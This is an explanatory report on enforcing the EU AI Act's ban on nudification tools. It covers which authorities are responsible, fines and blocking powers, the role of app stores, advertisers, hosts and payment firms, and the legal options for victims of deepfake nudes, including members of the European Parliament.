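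**Germany** is further along, with more than 40 new posts at its Bundesnetzagentur, according to Köver. The AI Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff, as the European Commission's *Article 70* sets out. But the German posts have to cover much more than nudification. The agency also collects and passes on information between German authorities and the EU, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* explains, and it has to help small companies and set up a test environment for new AI. If a tenth of the 40 people worked on nudification, each of the four would have to handle about 45 of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found.

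**Ireland** has divided enforcement among 15 existing bodies, coordinated by its new AI Office. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when a company builds a chatbot on its own model, so most cases about Google's or Meta's own AI would go to Brussels despite the companies' Irish headquarters. The Irish bodies would deal with smaller apps that use somebody else's model. NewsIreland.EU's expectation that the Irish office would be at the forefront of enforcement is therefore only partly right for this ban.

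**Italy** was the first EU country to pass a law implementing the AI Act. The law, in force since October 2025, made the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority. The agency answers to the prime minister, and critics objected that it was too close to the government to supervise AI. Italy's data protection authority had proposed itself for the job, citing its independence.

The legal objection is weaker for nudification than for other uses of AI. Every market surveillance authority must be independent, but the Bundesnetzagentur explains that the stricter requirement of full independence covers biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control and justice, and a nudification site falls under none of these. There is still a practical concern. Somebody used AI to depict Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, in lingerie. If a site made nudes of her, an agency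 that answers to her would investigate it. Even if the agency's decision were correct, the operator could call it political, and an opposition politician with the same complaint would want to be sure that hers was handled as quickly.

### From a complaint to an order

Suppose a nurse in Graz, Austria, learns that a male colleague has used a website to turn her staff photo into a nude. The website advertises this service and runs on a model its operator downloaded.

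Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The nurse's trade union or a women's organisation could therefore complain for her, but in Austria they would have nowhere to send the complaint. They could try Germany's Bundesnetzagentur if the site is also open there, since the act does not restrict complaints to a country's own residents. However, the act only requires authorities to take complaints into account when they decide what to investigate, and it gives the nurse no right to a decision.

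The AI Office is responsible if the same company or group developed both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The site in this example meets neither condition, so a national authority is responsible for it. If the colleague had used Grok on X, the nurse could have complained to the AI Office through its online form, and Austria's lack of an authority would not have mattered. Austria's delay therefore does the most damage in cases involving purpose-built sites and small apps.

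In June, the Lithuanian regulator considered this division of work unsettled. The final law has since settled it in principle, but victims usually can't tell who developed the model behind a website. It would help if authorities forwarded misdirected complaints so that victims didn't have to start again.

An authority can monitor a system remotely and demand the provider's documents, data sets and source code. It can also propose a joint investigation with the Commission. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint to investigate, so the 81 members could ask for action from the first day.

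If the authority finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. Article 79 of the AI Act gives the operator at most 15 working days to comply. If the operator does nothing, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and those states then have 30 days to object, instead of the usual three months, because the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, every member state has to restrict the system.

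If the Bundesnetzagentur had opened a case on 2 December and investigated for six weeks, it could have issued its order on 13 January, and the operator would have had until 3 February to comply. If Germany then prohibited the site and informed the other countries the same day, they could object until 5 March. On the first day of the ban, Schilling demanded in Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026) that the sites go offline immediately. The normal procedure takes longer, though three months would still be fast compared with the case against X.

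The procedure also means that women in Austria are slightly better protected than the Greens suggested. If the operator left the EU because of a German order, the site would disappear in Austria as well as in Germany. But if the operator ignored the order, each country would have to restrict the site on its own territory, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia would have nobody to do it.

### When the operator is anonymous and outside the EU

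An authority can only send an order to someone it can identify. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but has no such rule for nudification sites. Such a rule would achieve little, because few people would register an address for an illegal business. Even if investigators find the owner, another country may refuse to collect an EU regulator's fine.

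The strongest remaining power is to block the site, under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would be effective, an authority can require that the content be removed from the website or that visitors be shown a warning. If nobody complies, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. When an anonymous operator ignores every letter, the authority could fairly easily show that nothing else works. It would also have to show that the risk is serious, meaning that it calls for rapid intervention. It should be able to do so for a site that makes thousands of nude images without consent.

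A block applies in only one country, so blocking a site throughout the EU would take 27 sets of orders. The operator can also reopen under a new name, and regulators would then have to repeat the work, perhaps every few weeks. Blocking a general image editor would be harder to justify because it would also shut out people who use it for harmless edits, such as brightening holiday photos.

Regulators can also act under privacy law, including in the three countries without an AI authority. A site that undresses someone in a photo processes that person's personal data, and every EU country has a data protection authority. In October 2025, the Italian authority used this law to order a nudification company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data. The Austrian or Belgian authority could try the same, although it would have just as much trouble collecting a fine.

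### What the fine would cost a small site

Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine is normally 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The EU normally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than 50 million euros or a balance sheet of no more than 43 million euros.

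| Example | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification site with ten employees | €5 million | €350,000 | €350,000 |
| Photo-editing company with 1,000 employees | €200 million | €14 million | €35 million |
| Large technology company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |

The small site therefore faces a maximum of 350,000 euros, a hundredth of the figure in the headlines. The photo-editing company faces the highest maximum relative to turnover, 17.5%, because it is too large for the exception and 7% of its turnover is less than the fixed amount. An operator can't get the lower limit just by splitting its business into small companies, because the EU counts linked companies together, but the authority has to discover the links first.

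Whether a fine of 350,000 euros would deter the operator depends on how much he earns from European visitors. About one in six visits to the sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz examined came from the EU. If his European visitors spend as much as the others, he earns roughly 830,000 euros a year from them, and the maximum fine would cost him about five months of that revenue. If he thinks there is only a one in four chance he will have to pay, the expected cost falls to 87,500 euros, or between five and six weeks of that revenue.

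A successful withdrawal order or an effective block would cost him the whole 830,000 every year. For small operators, regulators should therefore care more about closing the service in Europe than about the size of the fine. The lower limit makes sense for a start-up that misjudged its filters, but it is hard to see why a company whose only product is prohibited should benefit from it, and lawmakers could have excluded such companies.

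### Going to court without an authority

The European Commission says individuals and organisations can also enforce the ban directly in court. This is the most useful option for someone in a country without an authority to enforce the ban, because the ban already applies there and a judge can hear the case without a regulator's permission. The nurse in Graz could ask an Austrian court to order the operator to stop, and to award compensation if the conditions under Austrian law are met.

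A victim who sued would need the defendant's name and address, so an anonymous operator is as much of a problem for her as for a regulator. She would also have to pay a lawyer and gather evidence without a regulator's power to demand documents. She would have a better chance against a known company, such as the maker of a photo app with an office in Vienna and no working filter. If an organisation brought the case, it could spare her most of the cost and might obtain a ruling that helped other victims.

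### The Commission's answer

The Commission says that national authorities and its own AI Office could enforce the ban from the first day. That is correct for general chatbots such as Grok, and for countries whose authority has its powers. But it doesn't hold for a purpose-built nudification site in Belgium, Austria or Croatia, because the AI Office is responsible only for certain types of system and doesn't take on others when a country fails to appoint an authority.

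On 2 December, the Commission acted only under the Digital Services Act. It announced no case under the new ban, even though nine of the ten leading sites were still open. An authority may investigate for some time before saying so publicly, and a rushed case could have failed in court. But the Commission could have said which authority was looking at the best-known sites, which would have reassured victims without revealing any evidence.

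The Commission can also start infringement proceedings against the three countries, as the 81 members asked, and has been able to since August 2025. A government usually gets two months to answer the Commission's first letter and another two after a formal opinion. If the first letter went out in December, the case could hardly reach the Court of Justice before April. Pröll has promised that Austria will have its complaints body several months before then.

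## Google, Apple and Meta: the services through which users find the tools

On 2 December, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification tools that other people make. This was the only enforcement step it announced that day, and it concerned companies the new ban does not cover. The ban covers only those who offer a tool under their own name and those who use one outside their private life, although Stanciuc wrote that it "bites at every level of the chain". It therefore does not cover a store that lists somebody else's app or a card company that processes the payment.

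Critics see this as a gap because operators depend on such companies for customers and income. Suppose a man sees an advertisement for a nudification app on Instagram, downloads the app from Apple's store and pays for a week's subscription with his Visa card. Regulators may never find the developer, but they can find Meta, Apple and Visa, and any of the three could have stopped the sale.

### The questions of 2 December

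The European Commission asked the services whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they do to stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The questions are based on the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce such risks.

The Commission can't fine a company for not answering a simple request for information, but it can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can demand the information in a formal decision and then impose a penalty for each day of delay. The Commission announced only "requests", so these were presumably simple ones.

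If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can open a formal case, as it did against X. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide turnover, nearly as much as the 7% for breaking the ban itself. But the Commission has no deadline, and its case against X has been slow.

Companies send their replies to the Commission, which doesn't normally publish them. Apple and Google had already defended themselves in October, in statements to the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group. According to the group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), Apple said it prohibits nudification apps and removes developers who add such functions after its review. Google said it investigates and acts when somebody detects or reports a violation.

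Outsiders can check some of this, because the Digital Services Act also gives researchers a right to public data from very large platforms. AlgorithmWatch used that right to study nudification tools. It obtained data from Apple and Google and was still negotiating with Meta.

The ban should also make the Commission's questions harder to answer. Under the Digital Services Act, illegal content includes offers of services that break EU law, so a store page for a purpose-built nudification app should now count. A store doesn't break the ban by listing such an app, and it isn't normally liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. But it can lose that protection if someone reports the app and it fails to act quickly.

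### Three counts of apps in the stores

The Tech Transparency Project searched both app stores in three investigations in 2026 and tested the apps it found with AI-generated pictures of women. The download and revenue figures come from the analytics firm AppMagic.

| Published | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 705 million | $117 million | Apple 27, Google 31 |
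| 15 April | 18 at Apple, 20 at Google | 483 million | $122 million | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| 19 October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Apple 25, Google 6 |

Euronews reported 705 million downloads of "deepfake porn apps", a figure that comes from the January count in Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. The description is misleading because many of the apps are general photo editors or face-swapping apps, and the count included apps that could only put a woman in a bikini. Nobody knows how many of the downloads led to a nude picture.

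The much higher totals in October than in April don't show that nudification increased. In April the researchers checked the top ten results for each of seven search terms. In October they checked the top 15 for each of 14 terms, including some for ordinary photo and video editing. Their 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, an average of about 41 million each. That is about two downloads for every three people on earth, which makes sense only if the list includes very popular apps that most people use for something else.

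EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) pointed out that the researchers did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce a fully nude image. Apple disputed the label for some of the editing apps. Since the EU ban doesn't cover a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, some of the 135 apps may be legal.

Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrote that Apple and Google had made 3.9 billion dollars from these apps. That figure was the apps' revenue, of which the stores take up to 30%. If customers paid 3.9 billion in total, the stores received at most about 1.2 billion, most of it probably from harmless uses. Sherman is right that the stores profit, and Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) noted that they also earn money from advertising.

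The smaller April study is better evidence against the stores. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, about 40% of the apps that came up in each store could make a woman nude or scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app, which Apple itself had sold. Both stores also suggested further search terms that led to more of them. (Grok came up too, but refused to undress the women in the test pictures.)

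In October the researchers set up accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. In Apple's store, parental controls reduced the number of apps he could get from 61 to 24. On Google Play he could get 51 apps with the controls and 47 without them, so the controls evidently made little difference. Age ratings depend largely on what developers declare about their own apps, and a developer who hides a sexual function won't declare it. The accounts were American, so the Commission still has to find out how the stores treat children in Europe.

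Some of these developers did not set out to undress people. A Polish company whose dress-up app had more than 10 million downloads acknowledged in January that the app shouldn't be able to make nudes, and said it had released stronger filters for Android the same day. Under the EU ban, such a company would have to provide adequate safeguards, and a letter from a regulator or an app store might be enough to make it do so. Other developers defended what their apps did, and one said that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition".

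### Apps that change after the review

Some apps look harmless when Apple or Google examines them. In early November, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that posed as everyday services such as language lessons and workout coaches. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the apps had been traced to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

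Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who investigated the network, told WIRED that the operator's server determined after installation whether a user would see the explicit version. According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), one apparent trigger was arriving through an advertisement on Meta. Apple removed 19 of the apps. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025, but if so, the ban didn't keep him from finding customers.

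Each company can miss what the network is doing because it sees only part of it. Apple's reviewer sees a pet-portrait app, while Meta sees a sexual advertisement but may never open the app it leads to. Meta could tell Apple and Google which apps these advertisements promote, and their reviewers could then install the apps through the advertisements' links, as a customer would.

Apple tightened its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The new wording explicitly prohibits apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and is stricter about hidden functions. Sherman said the change might be "empty talk" because Apple's rules already excluded such apps. An explicit rule makes it easier to reject an app, since Apple no longer has to argue about whether it is "just plain creepy", as it did under the old rule. But Apple's main problem was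 finding the apps, and the new wording doesn't help much with that.

Outside pressure has worked better, at least for apps that outsiders identify by name. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several of them, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). In August, Meta ran advertisements for an app, available in Apple's store, that made nude deepfakes of real women, including American politicians. The OECD's *Meta and Apple Fail to Block AI Deepfake App* (2026) attributed the app's removal to questions from journalists.

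Three American senators asked Apple and Google in November how they identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). The Commission should want the same answers. Removing an app after a journalist has found it is easy, but it doesn't show that the store reduces the risk on its own initiative. Removal also doesn't disable installed copies, and the apps that Apple and Google took down after the October study still worked on the researchers' phones.

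### Advertisements and search results

Meta prohibits advertisements for nudification tools but has run many of them. Indicator counted at least 9,156 for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025, and more than 25,000 over that year. In Meta's public advertisement archive, ISD found over 600 identical advertisements that had targeted British users between April and July 2025. Identical advertisements should be among the easiest for Meta to detect, since it only has to recognise what it has already rejected.

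On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis and Shultz still found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites they audited. That is only one site, though they may have missed others, and Meta can hardly claim that it didn't know about this kind of advertiser.

Some operators also pay other people to advertise for them. Graphika described schemes in which partners earn a share of the revenue from each customer they refer. One service claimed its partners had made $2.6 million, a figure Graphika could not verify. Referral links can appear anywhere, so a ban on Meta advertisements would not stop them.

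People who are already looking for nudification tools can find them through Google's search engine. In 2024, 404 Media found that searches for undressing apps returned promoted results, although Google's advertising rules prohibited them. On the first day of the EU ban, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak complained that a single question to Google or a chatbot can still produce a list of tools. The Commission didn't mention chatbots in its announcement of the requests, an omission that will matter more as more people use them instead of search engines.

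### Hosting, logins and payments

According to Grüne, all ten websites in the December audit used Cloudflare, and eight let visitors log in with a Google account. At least five accepted Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. Cloudflare delivers web pages quickly, protects sites against attacks and can hide the address of the server behind them. It doesn't necessarily store the sites themselves, so one that loses Cloudflare can stay online, though it will be slower and easier to trace.

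Indicator had found the same dependence in a larger sample. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of 85 sites, and Google logins worked on 53. Among the top ten sites in late 2025, five used Cloudflare and six accepted Google logins. A year later, all ten sites in the new audit used Cloudflare and eight accepted Google logins. The increase may partly reflect different sites and methods, but there is no sign that these companies were withdrawing. Visits to the leading sites also rose, from just over 10 million in October 2025 for the ten that Indicator tracked to more than 38 million a year later for the ten in the new audit.

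ISD found that the web domains rely on highly concentrated infrastructure and that connected groups often run several sites. A host that looked into one customer could therefore discover others. ISD also found that some sites, and most of the bots that make such images on the messaging service Telegram, accept Telegram's own currency. People can buy this currency through the Apple and Google stores, so the two companies may earn money even from tools that neither lists.

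### Making the helpers responsible

Lena Schilling, the Austrian Green, demanded that companies "such as Google, Visa and Mastercard" that profit from the sites be held responsible. She didn't say how, but to satisfy her they would presumably have to stop serving the sites. Van Sparrentak added Meta and the app stores to the list, and argued that anyone who profits from online violence is complicit in it.

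In their brief for Agora, Shultz and colleagues proposed more specific measures, namely due-diligence duties and "failure to prevent" liability for intermediaries. In practice, a payment company would have to find out what a new customer sells before accepting the account, and check again if it received complaints. Agora would introduce these rules through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law.

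The British model makes companies liable only for people who act for them, such as employees and agents. The owner of a nudification site does not act for Visa, so lawmakers would have to extend the model considerably to make Visa responsible for a customer. If they kept the British defence of adequate procedures, Visa could escape liability by showing that it had made a serious effort, even if one site had fooled it.

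Making card companies liable for the misuse of photo apps would carry a greater risk of overblocking than the ban itself. A card company earns very little from any single app, so it might drop the whole category rather than risk liability. Something similar happened in December 2020, when Visa and Mastercard suspended payments on Pornhub after reports of child abuse videos there. Within days Pornhub had removed millions of videos from unverified users, including many that were presumably lawful.

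Instead of removing every photo editor, app stores could require face-swapping apps to refuse to make non-consensual nudes, and test them at random after approval. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make such nudes, while 16 refused some of the attempts, Indicator reported. The other 30 apparently refused every attempt, so other developers should be able to do the same. Stores should test for nudity as the ban defines it, because using the Tech Transparency Project's broader category would also lead them to remove lawful clothing apps.

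Smaller intermediaries can do less. A hosting company with three employees cannot inspect every customer's website, and if the law required such inspections, its customers would probably move to Amazon. The Digital Services Act prohibits general duties to monitor content, so Agora's rule would have to focus on who companies' customers are and how companies respond to warnings. Lawmakers could also limit the strictest liability to large companies, as Britain did with its offence of failing to prevent fraud.

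Operators can also switch to companies that vet them less. They can replace a Google login with an email address in an afternoon, and many hosts could take Cloudflare's place. Visa and Mastercard are much harder to replace, because some customers who would pay by card won't bother to buy cryptocurrency first. iPhone owners in the EU can install other app stores, but most people look for apps in Apple's. Regulators should therefore start with payments and app stores, where operators would lose the most customers by switching.

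### What the EU can do without a new law

The Commission can already use the Digital Services Act against the four services it questioned, including over advertisements and age limits. Anyone can report an illegal app to a store or an illegal site to its host. National authorities can also ask the stores for help identifying anonymous developers, because the act requires stores to collect the names and contact details of businesses that sell to consumers. Those details may be false, but they could still be more useful than the public email addresses the Tech Transparency Project had to rely on, where several of its messages bounced.

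The EU's market surveillance regulation also lets those authorities restrict access to apps and websites. If an authority finds that an app breaches the ban, it could, as a last resort, require a store to stop offering the app.

EU law places no general duty on service providers to check their customers before abuse comes to light. Agora pointed out that the strongest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest services, while most of the harm occurs on small sites. Smaller hosts have to deal with reports but don't have to look for nudification sites, and the act doesn't cover card payments. Making providers liable for failing to prevent abuse would therefore require new legislation, which could take years.

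Companies can already act against nudification tools. Apple, Google and Meta prohibit them in their own rules, and a payment company can normally drop a merchant that breaks the law. Purpose-built sites that offer nudification in the EU have been breaking the law since 2 December.

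## Women in the European Parliament: images already online and the people who make them

The EU ban on AI nudification tools doesn't require anyone to delete images that already exist, and it leaves most private users to national criminal law. Critics of these gaps often cite a study of the European Parliament that Agora Digitale Transformation presented in Strasbourg on 5 October 2026, two months before the ban began.

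Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and concluded that 50 of them, 46 women and four men, were "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". That is about one in six of the women in Parliament and fewer than one in 100 of the men. The 50 belong to parties from the Left to the far right.

### Depicted in or associated with

The researchers ran the searches between 26 and 30 September through ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites. They did not download any pictures or contact anyone who made them. They sorted the results into five categories.

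| What the search result led to | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image of the member, still online | 8 |
| A gateway site, which links a page about the member to a nudification tool | 22 |
| An active page under the member's name, source photos, or a forum request for a fake | 11 |
| A page that has lost its content or perhaps never had any | 37 |
| A site that the authorities have taken offline | 26 |

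The numbers add up to 104 because many members appear in more than one row. Only the members in the first row are known to have a fake of them online now. All eight are women, or about one in 35 of the women in Parliament.

The researchers found no images still online of the other 42 members. Some of them may have appeared on a site that the authorities later seized. Others may never have appeared in a fake, because some site operators put politicians' names on empty pages to attract people who search for them. ABC Color's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026), a news agency report, did not make this distinction and stated that all 50 members had appeared in fake pornographic images.

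Association with such material can still hurt a politician, because a voter who searches for her name and sees it next to the title of a pornographic page may assume that the pictures exist. A forum request is worse, since it shows that somebody is asking strangers to make a fake of her. She can demand the removal of a fake nude, but she may have no legal right to have a request removed if it contains only her name.

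Eight is probably too low a count of the members who appear in fakes, because Google doesn't index private chats or closed forums, and nobody can count the pictures that people keep on their own computers. The count of 50 may be too high. Some of the 200 sites deal in "celebrity leaks" or in photos taken secretly in public, so a member's name on one of them does not prove that anyone used AI.

*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an earlier audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments, found sexualised deepfakes of 138 women and nine men, or one in 14 women and one in 500 men. Women were still 33 times as likely as men to be affected after adjustment for age, prominence, political leaning and other factors. Rochel (2026) reported the combined total in the headline *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* ("At least 147 members of parliament were targets of sexualised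 deepfakes"). The European Parliament study found a rate for women more than twice as high as the national one, but it searched a larger set of sites, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Both studies found that prominent women were more exposed, which could affect who stays in politics. Shultz and his colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of the women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work completely.

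### Gateway sites

A gateway site has a page about a named person, with her biography, social media accounts or official portrait, and a direct link to a nudification tool. The page may contain no sexual images, but it lets a visitor make a fake in a few clicks, without having to search for a photo or a tool.

Even if a member of Parliament deleted every private picture of herself, the gateway site could use her official portrait, which she has to publish as part of the job.

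The ban covers nudification tools, but probably not gateway sites, which only link to them. If the same person runs both, a regulator can pursue that person as the tool's provider, but must first discover the connection. Shultz and his colleagues therefore want the ban to cover gateway sites too.

They also argue that these pages already break EU privacy law by combining a person's data for an unlawful purpose. The Digital Services Act may also help, because its rules on reports about illegal apps could apply to links that promote an illegal tool.

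Extending the ban would still be useful, because an AI regulator could then act against a gateway site without having to prove who owns the tool. Lawmakers would have to word the extension carefully so that it does not outlaw, for example, a newspaper article that names the tool and shows a portrait of a minister who has been a victim. They could limit it to pages that invite visitors to use the tool on the person described.

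### What a victim can do about an existing picture

A hypothetical member of Parliament learns from her assistant that a small website outside the EU shows a realistic nude of her. A user has copied it to a large social network, and both pages appear in Google searches for her name.

A member whose picture is already online has to use laws other than the ban to get it removed. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, points out that a platform's confirmation that it received a report, the removal of the post and access to support are three separate things, and the member needs all of them.

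The quickest option for an MEP who finds a nudified picture of herself on a social network is to report it to the network. Under the Digital Services Act, the network must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely" manner and tell her how she can challenge the decision. But she has to say where each copy is, so she or her assistant has to find every one.

Platforms must prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, organisations that national authorities have approved for their expertise. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law* (Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning, 2024) criticised the lack of organisations dedicated to supporting online victims among those approved at the time. Germany has since approved HateAid, where Benning works, so the member could ask a group like HateAid to report the picture for her.

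A small website is harder to deal with. It also has to accept reports if it serves users in the EU, but its operator may not answer them. The woman shown in the images can then report the page to the company that hosts it. If that company is also outside the EU and ignores her report, her remaining option is to go to the authorities.

Data protection law also lets her demand that the website and the social network erase the picture. They must normally tell her within a month what they have done. If they refuse to erase it, she can complain to her national data protection authority or go to court.

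Asking a platform to remove an image often goes badly. *Non-Consensual Sharing of Intimate Images (NCII) in Europe*, a note from the French women's groups Osez le Féminisme and CLEF, describes platforms that refuse to remove a picture because the victim's name does not appear with it, or that ask for a court order first. A member of the European Parliament can probably overcome the first objection because her face is well known, but a nurse or a student may not be able to.

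A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened this claim. The case concerned a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that Russmedia, which ran the Romanian classifieds site, should have identified advertisements containing such sensitive data and checked who was placing them before publication. The ruling was about an online marketplace, so it may not apply to every social network, but it makes it harder for a site to argue that its duties begin only when a victim complains.

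She can also ask Google to remove the pages from the results for her name. This doesn't delete the picture, but far fewer people will come across it. Google has a form for fake sexual images, and EU privacy law gives her an enforceable right to removal. However, Shultz and his colleagues point out that the right applies to one web address and one person at a time.

Search results can also remain after the pages they link to are gone. In June 2026, the authorities seized a well-known site for fake nudes of public figures. Nearly four months later, Google still returned results from it for ten members of Parliament. The earlier audit of national parliaments had found 47 such results more than a month after the seizure. A dead link does much less damage than a live picture, but it still connects a woman's name with pornography, and she would have to request each removal herself.

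Finally, she can go to the police, who can try to identify whoever posted the picture. A platform report or a request to Google won't do that. The police may not take the case seriously; victims in AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* described officers who accused them of overreacting. A member of Parliament can expect more attention than most, but her case still depends on her country's criminal law. Italy has had a specific offence for spreading deepfakes since October 2025, but the authorities act on it only if the victim files a complaint.

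Shultz found that exposure was no lower among politicians in countries with deepfake laws, and he blames poor enforcement. That is plausible, but his data cannot rule out other explanations. Some of the laws are very new, and a picture of an Italian politician may come from someone in another country and appear on a site that people can open anywhere.

### Forty-eight hours

None of the EU laws the victim can use sets a fixed deadline for removing the picture. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and his colleagues. In the EU, the platform must act in a timely manner, which she and the platform may interpret very differently.

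A fixed deadline, such as 48 hours, would make a breach easy to prove. A regulator would only need to check whether the picture was still online 48 hours after it was reported, without examining the platform's workload or staffing. A deadline would also help people without a press office, such as students, because a platform may respond to them more slowly than to a member of Parliament.

A deadline would help less with the small website, because an operator who ignores the present rules would probably ignore that too. Even fast removal can come too late. Russmedia deleted the fake advertisement within an hour of the woman's request, but other websites had already copied it.

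The main argument against a short deadline is that platforms would remove lawful pictures. The American law protects a platform that deletes lawful material in good faith, so a platform in doubt has good reason to delete. If a cartoon showed a minister as a naked emperor, he could report it as an intimate image, and a moderator with hundreds of reports to review might remove it without looking closely. Someone who wanted to harm a sex worker's business could report pictures she had published herself and get them removed.

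Rigotti and her co-authors acknowledge the criticism that the reporting system already lets private companies control sexual expression without involving a court. They still favour quick removal, because the abuse itself drives women and girls out of public discussion. They are right that both removing images and leaving abuse online can limit free expression. But a wrongful removal is easier to correct, since a platform can restore a cartoon after a few days but cannot retrieve a nude that strangers have saved.

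Who triggers a removal deadline matters as much as how long it is. Under the American law, the deadline runs from a valid request by the victim. The French groups want platforms to have 24 to 48 hours from an order by a competent authority. Their model is the EU's rules on terrorist content, which give platforms one hour. Having an authority check requests first would stop most abusive ones, but if it took three weeks to issue an order, the victim could wait three weeks and two days for the image to be removed.

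A better rule would combine the two. The platform would have to hide a realistic intimate image within 48 hours of a credible report from the person in it, tell the uploader, and restore the image if the report was wrong. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must already give uploaders reasons for a removal, most must offer an appeal, and they must suspend people who frequently send obviously unfounded reports, so only the deadline is missing. Cartoons could stay up during the check, because a moderator can usually see in seconds that they are not realistic.

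### The man who made the picture

Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?* correctly describes the ban as applying to all deployers, whether organisations or individuals. But a person who uses an AI tool privately is not a deployer, so a man who makes a nude image of a member of the Parliament at home for himself does not break the ban.

Other cases are clearly professional. A man who sells fakes of politicians to order is a deployer even if he works alone. A campaign worker who makes a fake of a rival candidate as part of his job would very likely be one too.

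It is harder to classify someone who makes a fake for no money and posts it where thousands of people can see it. The Court of Justice decided in 2003 that, under data protection law, publishing someone's data on the open internet is not a purely personal activity. A regulator could argue that the same should apply under the AI Act. But the maker can reply that the Act is about his use of the system, which was private, and that posting the result was a separate act. The Commission could settle this in its final guidelines. If it doesn't, regulators are unlikely to pursue individual users while so many providers remain in business.

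The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/1385, sets out the EU's criminal rules, which member states must implement through their own laws. Article 5 requires them to make it a crime to intentionally produce or alter material so that a person appears to take part in sexually explicit activities, and then make it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Threatening to do this in order to force someone to do something must also be a crime.

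The offence applies only if the maker publishes the picture. If the member's colleague keeps fake nudes of her on his laptop and shows them to nobody, the directive does not require her country to punish him. This is partly because the EU has the constitutional power to set minimum rules only for certain serious cross-border crimes, and it based these rules on its power over computer crime.

The directive also has a gap for pictures that he does publish. Its clause on manipulated material mentions sexually explicit activities but not nudity. Rigotti and her co-authors conclude that it leaves out the typical product of a nudification tool, an image of a woman simply standing naked. The clause on genuine images does include intimate parts, and a prosecutor could try to apply it to a fake, but the body in the picture isn't the woman's own. The AI Act's ban expressly covers realistic intimate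 parts. The EU therefore now prohibits companies from offering tools for making such pictures, but its criminal rules may not require member states to punish people who post them.

The table compares what the two laws cover, if the maker is a private person unless stated otherwise.

| What he does | Ban in the AI Act | Directive's minimum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a fake nude and keeps it | No | No |
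| Posts the fake nude publicly | Disputed | Probably not |
| Posts a fake video of her having sex | Disputed | Yes, if serious harm is likely |
| Threatens to post that video unless she resigns | No, for the threat | Yes |
| Makes fakes for paying customers | Yes | Only if he also makes them public |

The requirement that the material be public could also cause trouble in court. The French groups read the directive as excluding WhatsApp chats and closed forums. Rigotti and her co-authors consider the limits unclear. They think that sending a picture to a woman's employer and colleagues could count as public, while sending it to her family might not. The preamble refers to material "potentially reaching a number of persons", which could well include a chat group with 30 members.

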